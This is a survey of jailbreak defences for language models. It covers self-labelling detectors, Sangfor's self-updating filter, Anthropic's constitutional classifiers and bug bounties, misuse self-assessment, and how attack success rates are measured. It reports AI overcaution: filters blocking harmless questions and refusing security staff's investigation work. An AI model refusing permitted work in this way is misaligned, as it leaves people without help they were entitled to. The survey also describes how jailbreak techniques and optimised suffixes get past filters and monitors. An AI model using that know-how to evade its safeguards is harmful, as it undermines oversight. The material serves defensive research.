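Here *ρ* is how far examples move between updates, and 1/*R* is the margin that training tries to keep between the examples and the classifier's boundary. The result holds only if the movement is smaller than the margin. Even with no movement, the bound doubles at every update, so if the loss starts at 0.002, the bound passes 1, the maximum possible loss, after nine updates. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case where the loss does grow exponentially.

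Retraining a classifier in small steps as its data changes can work much better than retraining it in one large step. In an experiment with dated school portraits, a classifier's accuracy fell from 98% on the early photographs to 75% on much later ones. Self-training directly on the late photographs raised it to 77%, while self-training progressively through the years in between raised it to 84%.

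Piet and colleagues attribute their success to slow drift. The fixed detector's confidence in its verdicts on jailbreaks declined gradually, so each week's detector could label the next week's prompts almost perfectly. Self-labelling did much worse when they changed the conditions, as these miss rates at 1% false positives show:

| Conditions | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
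| One month of initial labels, weekly updates | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly updates | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly updates | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One month, training only the final classification layer | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| One month, using the smaller TinyLlama | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

In three of these five settings, self-labelling was worse than leaving the detector unchanged. Retraining on only the half of the prompts the detector was least sure about also removed the benefit, with a miss rate of 2.2%. The researchers ran each variation once, and the fixed detector's results varied by about two points between runs of the main experiment, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The gap between self-labelling and correct labels is more consistent.

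How well self-labelling works may also depend on the proportion of attacks. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) report in *ADAPT* that DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that learned from its own labels, had seemed to work, but its performance collapsed when other researchers tested it with a realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps. Piet and colleagues' data contain one jailbreak for every five harmless prompts, and they didn't test self-labelling with jailbreaks as rare as one in 10,000 prompts. If jailbreaks were that rare, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would add about ten harmless prompts to its jailbreak examples for every real jailbreak.

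They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so their results don't rule out deliberate poisoning. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that tampering with 1% of the training data could make a filter retrained on observed attacks block many harmless requests or miss many harmful ones.

### Testing what a prompt does

Self-labelling is unreliable for attacks unlike any the detector has seen, so Piet and colleagues added a second method that needs no training or labels. Their active monitor first checks whether the chatbot's reply was harmful. If so, GPT-4o-mini separates the harmful question from the text around it. The monitor then puts ten other harmful questions into that text, one at a time, and sends each resulting prompt to Mistral 7B. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor flags a jailbreak.

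The ten questions ask for different kinds of harm so that the monitor doesn't misclassify a long story as a reusable jailbreak. Such a story may lead the model to ignore the inserted question and produce the same violent scene every time, which counts as only one kind of harm.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The self-trained detector did better. One of the monitor's false alarms was a request to summarise research on awareness of child abuse. The monitor also acts too late to stop the first harmful reply unless the system holds that reply back.

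The monitor did much better than the self-trained detector on optimised suffixes, which Piet and colleagues had left out of their main data. They combined 24 GCG suffixes with 50 harmful requests. Among the prompts that got a harmful reply, the monitor caught 79% and the detector 14%. For AutoDAN, the figures were 51% and 10%. Ten months of retraining on jailbreaks written by people therefore gave the detector little protection against suffixes. A perplexity filter, which takes little compute, would probably have caught the GCG prompts, as it did in the laboratory tests, but not the fluent ones from AutoDAN.

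All 24 suffixes were general-purpose. The monitor is likely to miss a suffix optimised for a single request, because the attack may stop working once the monitor replaces the question. It missed some hand-written jailbreaks for this reason.

### A self-evolving filter in production

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a filter that the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies has updated from live traffic since April 2026. The filter has 1.7 billion parameters and checks both prompts and replies. Sangfor updates it when it fails on a new jailbreak technique or on a harmful subject missing from its training data. The company's security staff find new techniques through customer reports, their own attacks, research papers and online forums.

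Customers report most of the missing subjects, but the system also searches for them. It measures how far each conversation is from its ten nearest training examples and groups the most distant conversations. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new threat, a harmless change in use or noise. An update starts only after a person has confirmed the threat and supplied at least 30 examples.

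Three AI agents then carry out the update:

- The generation agent writes about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a jailbreak technique, it works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to requests that staff have already labelled. For a new subject, it also writes harmless requests on the same subject, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the subject itself.
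- The validation agent checks the labels and has the current filter judge each example eight times. It keeps every example the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and a quarter or half of the easy ones.
- The routing agent retrains the filter from its base model on all the examples kept so far. It releases the new version if the F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise it orders more training or new examples, and after a second failure it hands the problem to staff.

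The filter's classifications only help decide which examples to keep. Unlike the self-labelling detector, it doesn't supply its own training labels. Ming and colleagues retain human confirmation partly because it makes the process harder to poison.

### Six rounds of updates

The researchers followed six of the threats Sangfor dealt with between April and June 2026. The table gives the filter's F1 score on each.

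| Round and threat | Before its update | After its update | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| 2. False claims about territory | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 3. Dangerous safety advice | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 4. Help with gambling | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| 5. Role-play | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| 6. Requests disguised as mathematics | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

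The filter's score on each threat fell by no more than 0.6 points between the update for that threat and the final update, which suggests that retraining on all the accumulated examples prevented forgetting. On six general safety benchmarks, the final filter scored between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than the original. The score on one of these benchmarks fell by 4 points in round four but later mostly recovered.

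The test sets make the gains look larger than they would be on ordinary traffic, because Sangfor drew them largely from harmful prompts the filter had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. Three further sets reproduce published attacks that use classical Chinese, role-play and logical notation. These sets contain no harmless prompts, so detection rates can be calculated directly from their F1 scores. Detection rose from about 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 70% to 94% for role-play and from 56% to 86% for logical notation. These gains are substantial, but the final filter still missed about one in seven of the logical notation attacks.

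Ming and colleagues give false-positive rates for only two threats. On the gambling set, the original filter flagged 71 of 399 harmless prompts (17.8%), and the version released after that round flagged 6 (1.5%). On the role-play set, the number fell from 430 of 643 (66.9%) to 11 (1.7%). The original filter had apparently learned to treat role-play itself as suspicious, and the harmless role-play examples corrected this. The researchers don't report how many harmless requests the filter blocks across all of Sangfor's traffic, which customers would notice.

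A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples are weak in such languages.

The researchers also tested AdaptiveGuard, the filter by Yang and colleagues that updates itself when a prompt looks unfamiliar. It never updated on the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, because they looked like ordinary text.

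### What ordinary traffic leaves out

Neither study reports an optimised suffix in traffic. Piet and colleagues excluded such attacks because they considered them less common, expensive and dependent on expertise, so their data can't show how common they are. Ming and colleagues describe six of the 15 threats they counted. Three of the six are jailbreak techniques, and none of those uses an optimised suffix. Their count also includes only threats that someone noticed.

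Traffic is more informative about harmless use. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Uber that first runs in "shadow mode", observing requests without blocking any. Developers can then add legitimate requests they hadn't anticipated to the filter's description of permitted use before the filter starts blocking customers' requests.

Most people who send jailbreaks copy one that already works, but a determined attacker studies the filter. Research on malware suggests that retraining can help much less against attackers of this kind. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested malware detectors over three years against programs trained to evade them. Regular updates with newly labelled samples nearly doubled the detectors' score on ordinary software, from 26.7 to 49.8. But they lowered the success rate of attackers with access to the detector's internals only from 99.9%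 to 98.2%, and that of attackers without it from 93.9% to 88.5%. Adversarial training stopped almost all of these attacks but hardly helped with drift, the ordinary change in software over time. Combining the two methods kept most of the protection against drift, while the attackers succeeded about 20% of the time.

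## Red-teaming and production records of deployed classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paid people to attack its filters and has measured how often those filters interrupt ordinary users. The paid attackers could change a prompt after seeing it fail, unlike the simulated users in the ten-month jailbreak data, who copied existing templates.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed harmful answers to most questions in a field. They worried most about an untrained person trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That person would need help with many steps and couldn't check the answers, so a trick that worked on only one question would help little.

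### Written rules and synthetic examples

The classifiers learn from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns the rules into training data as follows:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes any refusals.
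2. Programs rewrite these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them or putting them into known jailbreak formats, sometimes several at once.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless prompts and replies to keep false positives down.

Rapid Response needs one real example of an attack before it can update a filter. For these classifiers, the developers generate attacks in advance and can cover a new threat by editing the rules and generating more data.

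One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the reply. The prompt classifier also learns to block requests to answer in code, which would otherwise hide the reply's meaning from the second classifier. The reply classifier produces a score after every token, so the system can stop a harmful reply partway through. Its training loss is:

> loss = *λ* × next-token loss + sum over positions of −log *p*(correct label | reply so far)

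The label describes the whole reply, so the classifier learns to predict from the opening whether the rest will be harmful. The first term, weighted by *λ*, keeps training it on ordinary text prediction. Later in training, the researchers gradually replace each position's probability of harm with the highest so far, because the system can't undo a decision to stop. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.6, the reply ends at the second token and the 0.3 makes no difference.

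Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that the reply classifier mitigates. A suffix changes the prompt, but the harmful reply it produces looks much like any other. Their main results don't include a separate attack success rate for optimised suffixes.

### The first bug bounty

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and an estimated 183 actively participated. They received a description of the system and ten questions about the four kinds of weapon. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the attacker got the model to answer, and $95,000 in all.

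A language model graded each answer against a list of key points from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's answers did on average. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at this standard, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The abstract's "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of that range.

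Some of the answers that passed were less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. Participants did best by making the questions sound harmless or by getting very long replies, which scored points through volume. One report seemed at first to be a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty on the first-generation system. Sharma and colleagues report none, so the summary may refer to a different programme.

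The system that withstood these attacks refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, and it left attackers far less room to find a gap than a more permissive filter would have.

### The version with fewer refusals

To reduce refusals, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted subjects, generated more varied data and reset the thresholds. They first set limits on false positives, such as at most 5 added percentage points on OR-Bench's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. They also built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to save computation.

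The improved system refused about 1.74% of traffic with the original rules on all four kinds of weapon. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The researchers tested the chemical-weapons version on automatically generated jailbreaks, including techniques they had left out of training. It blocked 95% of them, while Claude's own safety training blocked 14%. But the paid attackers had only tried to break the system that refused 44% of traffic. The 2025 study therefore includes no system with both a practical refusal rate and a record of resisting human attackers.

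### Reading both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) supplied that record. Further attacks on the first-generation design had succeeded because it judged the prompt and the reply separately, and some replies looked harmless without the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between those two scores suggests that other attacks could reduce the model's capability less.

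An exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt, replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers. It used 50% more computation. A cascade offset this increase by having a small classifier check every exchange and send about 10% of them to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check.

In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the chat model's hidden states, which the model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

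A harmful exchange can begin the same way as a harmless one, so ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards "50% likely to be harmful". To avoid this, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss by the exponential of that average. A position with an average of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe can therefore treat the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty, but it is heavily penalised for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

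If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

> final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A positive score means harm is more likely than not. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, so the second check can reverse the result of the first. The combination works well partly because the probe's and classifier's predictions on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so both layers are less likely to fail on the same attack.

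### Four systems under attack

Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack each system, this time by trying to get answers to eight questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Computation, relative to first system | Production traffic refused |
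|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts should have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The attempts also aren't independent, since one person may send hundreds of variations on the same idea. The systems guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

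Four attacks on the first system got answers to all eight questions at half detail, as did one on the exchange classifier. No attack did so on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Expert attackers outside the paid programme were a harder test, and they found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade with substantial effort and automated tools.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, beginning on 1 December 2025, during which the filter ran in shadow mode and blocked nothing. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 study. The improvement in the table is smaller, about a third, because the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The filter's computation fell much more, from 23.7% of the amount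 used to run the model to about 1%.

### One million requests

The same invented service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks. With a better filter that catches 95% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it would block 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests a day. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be attacks.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks blocked | Share of blocked requests that are attacks |
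|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50,000 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | about 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 95 | 16% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raises the value in the last column about eightfold, while catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would hardly change it. So a developer may work harder to remove the last few tenths of a percent of false positives than to catch the last few attacks.

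Small tests can't measure rates this low. In a preliminary test on synthetic data, Anthropic's classifier for nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of harmful queries and flagged no harmless ones. Overall accuracy was 96.2%, so roughly three-quarters of the queries must have been harmful. If a filter flags none of the 100 harmless prompts in a test, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%, which would block 30,000 of every million harmless requests.

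The average also doesn't show whose requests get blocked. Suppose biologists send 10,000 of the million requests, and half of the 5,000 wrongly blocked requests are theirs. The filter then blocks a quarter of the biologists' harmless requests but only about 0.25% of everyone else's.

### Flagging for review

A filter can flag a conversation for staff to review later instead of blocking it, so the user still gets the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, in use at Anthropic since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence reason.

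This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The increase is under 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article.

On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another model, which may be wrong. According to the article on 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the examples from which Claude learned to make these assessments. If Mythos Preview can't recognise some kind of misuse, Claude may miss it too, and a test against a similar model wouldn't reveal the gap.

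A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking. It would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, a rate 20 times the 0.05% of traffic that the final constitutional classifier would have refused. It can work for review, because staff don't have to read every flag. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups each day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the security team. If flags fell at random on 1% of harmless conversations, a user with 20 conversations a day would get three or more flags only about one day in a thousand. But real false alarms cluster, because someone who studies malware will trigger the same mistake repeatedly. Administrators can therefore add a list of permitted research to the instruction.

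Self-assessment was much less effective when used to block than when used to flag silently. In a test reported by the same article, blocking lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which wording had failed and try another. They can't see a silent flag, but a harmful answer reaches the user before anyone reviews it.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped them improve their other classifiers. According to 凤凰网, in one case it found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. A conversation that only self-assessment flags could serve as a training example for a blocking filter, much as an observed jailbreak does in Rapid Response.

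The company normally has to keep conversations to review patterns across them, but some business customers don't allow it to keep theirs. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a version of this review for these customers that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. It has been in public testing since November 2026.

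### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it released Fable 5, because the underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. With this safety margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter's boundary reaches only low-risk material. When a classifier blocks a request, an older Claude model answers it instead, so a false positive usually gives the user a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

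The classifiers' margin was wide enough to catch school-level questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports one case in which the question "What is protein?" went to the older model, though the same question worked a day or so later. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

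Anthropic updated the filters twice that summer, with opposite effects on harmless requests. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that the filter should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. It had found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, so attackers could get the information elsewhere.

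In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it on newly generated data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new classifier passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the older model. Anthropic checked that it still generally caught harmful requests, but published no detection rate from before or after the change. Part of the reduction could have come from missing more harmful requests, though it is plausible that the more detailed rules led the classifier to flag fewer harmless ones.

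### Professionals whose work looks like an attack

Security staff take malware apart and study working exploits, so many of their requests resemble those a filter should block. In *The safety penalty*, an article for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that defenders lose time whenever a model refuses such work, while attackers choose a model that doesn't refuse. His main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The staff's usual commercial model refused to help them investigate. Switching to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model with fewer restrictions, delayed their response.

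Bianco recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready. He gives no refusal rates, and his account doesn't establish whether a separate filter blocked the Hugging Face request or the model had learned to refuse it.

His argument depends on how capable the unrestricted models are. If they can do nearly everything the restricted ones can, a filter mainly slows down defenders. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report support him on routine tasks, since the downloadable model Kimi K2.7 also produced the demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic aims its classifiers mainly at more advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits, where it considers its underlying model better than any other.

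Anthropic has responded to the professionals by narrowing what the filters cover and giving verified users a less restricted model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to selected partners for defensive security work. For biology, Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic says makes it unusable for professional research. Anthropic says a separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals other Claude models with more permissive biology filters. Such a programme doesn't help someone who hasn't enrolled before an emergency.

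Verified access also moves part of the risk from the filter to the vetting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without adequate screening. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

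## What a low attack success rate can and cannot show

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on 40 harmful requests, and most of the MixAT results also rest on 40. If an attack fails on all 40, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0%, but the true rate could still be about 7%. Call the true rate *p*, the share of all similar requests on which the attack would succeed. The chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches:

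> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

If no attack succeeds on 40 requests, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.2%, at 95% confidence. With 100 requests the limit falls to 3.0%, and with 240 to 1.2%. These limits assume that the requests were chosen at random, but the MixAT tests used the first 40 suitable ones in HarmBench.

*MIXAT* tested the trained Zephyr model with the plain version of each request and four attacks. All five failed on the first 40 requests, but in the larger test of 240 requests, at least one succeeded on 16.

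Comparing two defences takes even more data. Suppose an attack succeeds on two of 40 requests against one defence and on five of 40 against another. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 43% of the time if the defences were equally good.

Tests of over-refusal have the same problem, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of CAT's five authors. OpenAI had reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than other leading models and refused fewer harmless requests. On XSTest's 250 harmless requests, o1 answered about 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222, a gap that chance alone would produce about 12% of the time. OpenAI's larger internal tests supported its claim, but the public XSTest was too small to do so.

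### One attack or any of seven

CAT's results on Qwen 2.5 14B look very good or very bad depending on which attack success rate is reported. *MIXAT* reports that GCG succeeded on 5% of requests, that all seven attacks averaged 25%, and that at least one attack succeeded on 92.5% of requests. PAIR succeeded on 29 of the 40 requests, and other attacks succeeded on eight more.

The combined rate would have stayed at PAIR's 72.5% if all the attacks had succeeded on the same requests, and would have been about 93% if their successes had been independent. The actual rate was close to 93%, so the failure of one attack on a request gave little assurance that the others would fail too.

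The at-least-one ASR also depends on which attacks the researchers ran. Adding an attack can raise it but never lower it, so figures from studies that used different sets of attacks aren't directly comparable. A new attack may also work better than the seven tested.

Grading errors add up in the same way. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, seven attacks on a perfectly safe model would give an at-least-one ASR of 13%.

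### Trying the same prompt again

Chat services usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If a single reply is harmful with probability *p*, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *K* tries is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes the number 392 from an earlier study of Llama 2, which allowed its own attack 392 replies per request and GCG one. That study reported attack success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG, and concluded that its attack was more effective.

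Two models with the same ASR for single replies can have very different ASRs over repeated tries. Suppose a fifth of each model's replies are harmful. If one model always answers the same fifth of requests and never answers the others, its ASR is still 20% after 50 tries. If the other model answers every request one time in five, its ASR after 50 tries is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2. When they made its word choice more random, the single-reply ASR mostly stayed at about 20%, but more requests had a small chance of success, so the ASR over 49 tries rose.

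Most robustness studies avoid randomness by having the model always pick its most probable token. This makes tests easy to repeat, but Beyer and colleagues warn that a model may look safe in these tests and still give harmful answers on a service that samples tokens.

### The judge's mistakes

Researchers rarely read every reply. They use an automated judge, often another language model, to decide which replies are harmful, and its mistakes become part of the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result, which in words is:

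> measured ASR = (share of harmful replies caught × true ASR) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true ASR))

Suppose two models each have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, that model's measured ASR is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured ASR is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

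In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), Gao compared judges with human verdicts on 596 replies from HarmBench. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. For every 100 harmful replies, the classifier would therefore flag about 117 replies, some of them harmless, and the weakest chat model would flag about 7. A very low ASR measured with that chat model would be almost no evidence that a defence works.

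*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four specialised judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than guessing on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The test was unusually hard because it used only replies that another judge, StrongReject, had already flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade. But human reviewers considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless).

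Repeated sampling makes false alarms more likely, because the judge has more replies to misjudge. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered copies of a request, had the highest ASR of any attack before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

False alarms on their own would make a defence look worse than it is, but comparisons between models can be wrong in either direction, because safety training changes how a model writes and such replies may be new to the judge. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on 5.3 million replies from 25 models and found that the judges' attack success rates differed by up to 24% for some models and 25% for some attacks. In OpenAI's comparison, an automated judge found that o1 resisted 87.5% of harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.9%, a statistically clear lead. Human reviewers put the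 figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Tests that resemble the training data

A defence can also score well because its test data resembles its training data. Models can learn to refuse the command style of HarmBench and AdvBench requests, and to avoid the response openings that GCG optimises for, nearly all of which begin with "Sure, here" in these datasets.

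Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and measured how likely each was to begin its reply with "Sure, here's a blog post". Models trained with CAT or latent adversarial training gave this opening an extremely low probability. GCG aims at a fixed opening, so it may fail on these models even when a different opening would lead to a harmful answer. This could also partly explain why R2D2 resisted GCG and AutoDAN, which also aims at a fixed opening, much better than it resisted PAIR, which relies less on one.

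Results on a different set of requests are mixed. *MIXAT* tested several versions of Zephyr on 40 harmful requests from XSTest, both plainly and with three attacks. The at-least-one ASR for R2D2 rose from 70% on HarmBench to 95% on XSTest, while CAT's fell from 70% to 35%. The XSTest requests seem easier to refuse, since the undefended model answered only 25% of them without an attack, compared with 85% for HarmBench. That may explain CAT's lower ASR, but it makes R2D2's result look worse.

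### The Purple Problem

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* sets the rule that a model must never output the word "purple". A judge cannot make errors in applying this rule, so any failure comes from enforcing it rather than from defining it. The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that tend to bring up the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and kept 285 for testing.

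They first trained three models to prefer answers without the word "purple", then trained them further on questions with GCG suffixes attached. The table shows how often the replies contained the word.

| Model version and test | Llama | Vicuna | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, plain questions | 88.4% | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| After preference training, plain questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After preference training, with suffixes | at least 96.5% | at least 96.5% | at least 96.5% |
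| After adversarial training, with new suffixes found on the previous version | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After adversarial training, with suffixes found on this version | 91.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The suffixes in the fourth row were absent from the training data, but they were found using the weights from before adversarial training. When the researchers searched again on the new weights, the attack took more effort but succeeded nearly every time. A researcher who tested only the earlier suffixes could have reported a perfect defence. On Llama 2 Chat, the attack succeeded only under conditions that users of an ordinary chat service can't create.

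The experiment used static adversarial training, so we can't infer from it how R2D2 or CAT, which renew their attacks during training, would do on the same problem. But it shows that a model's ASR can differ widely between two attacks, even with the same questions and definition of harm, when only one of the attacks targets the finished model.

A filter that blocks every reply containing "purple" would completely solve the problem of keeping that word out of replies. The researchers found that filters can "solve" real benchmarks just as easily. They filtered replies from five models with the same tool that a toxicity benchmark uses for scoring, and measured toxicity fell to 0%. That result was certain, because the filter removed every reply the benchmark would have counted as toxic. If a filter and a judge miss similar kinds of harmful replies, a very low attack success rate may likewise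 reflect little more than their agreement.

A judge can also make a poor filter. When used as a filter, HarmBench's classifier rejected 64.3% of a model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

### What a higher cost is worth

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each one, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of these defences.

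Defenders can reply that an imperfect defence can still be useful. If an attack takes days of computing instead of minutes, fewer people will attempt it. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. On a hosted service, a long series of failed attempts may also reveal the attacker. Beyer and colleagues point out that providers could more easily filter an attack that sends many similar prompts. Once the developer has seen one successful attack, a method such as Rapid Response can use it to update the filter.

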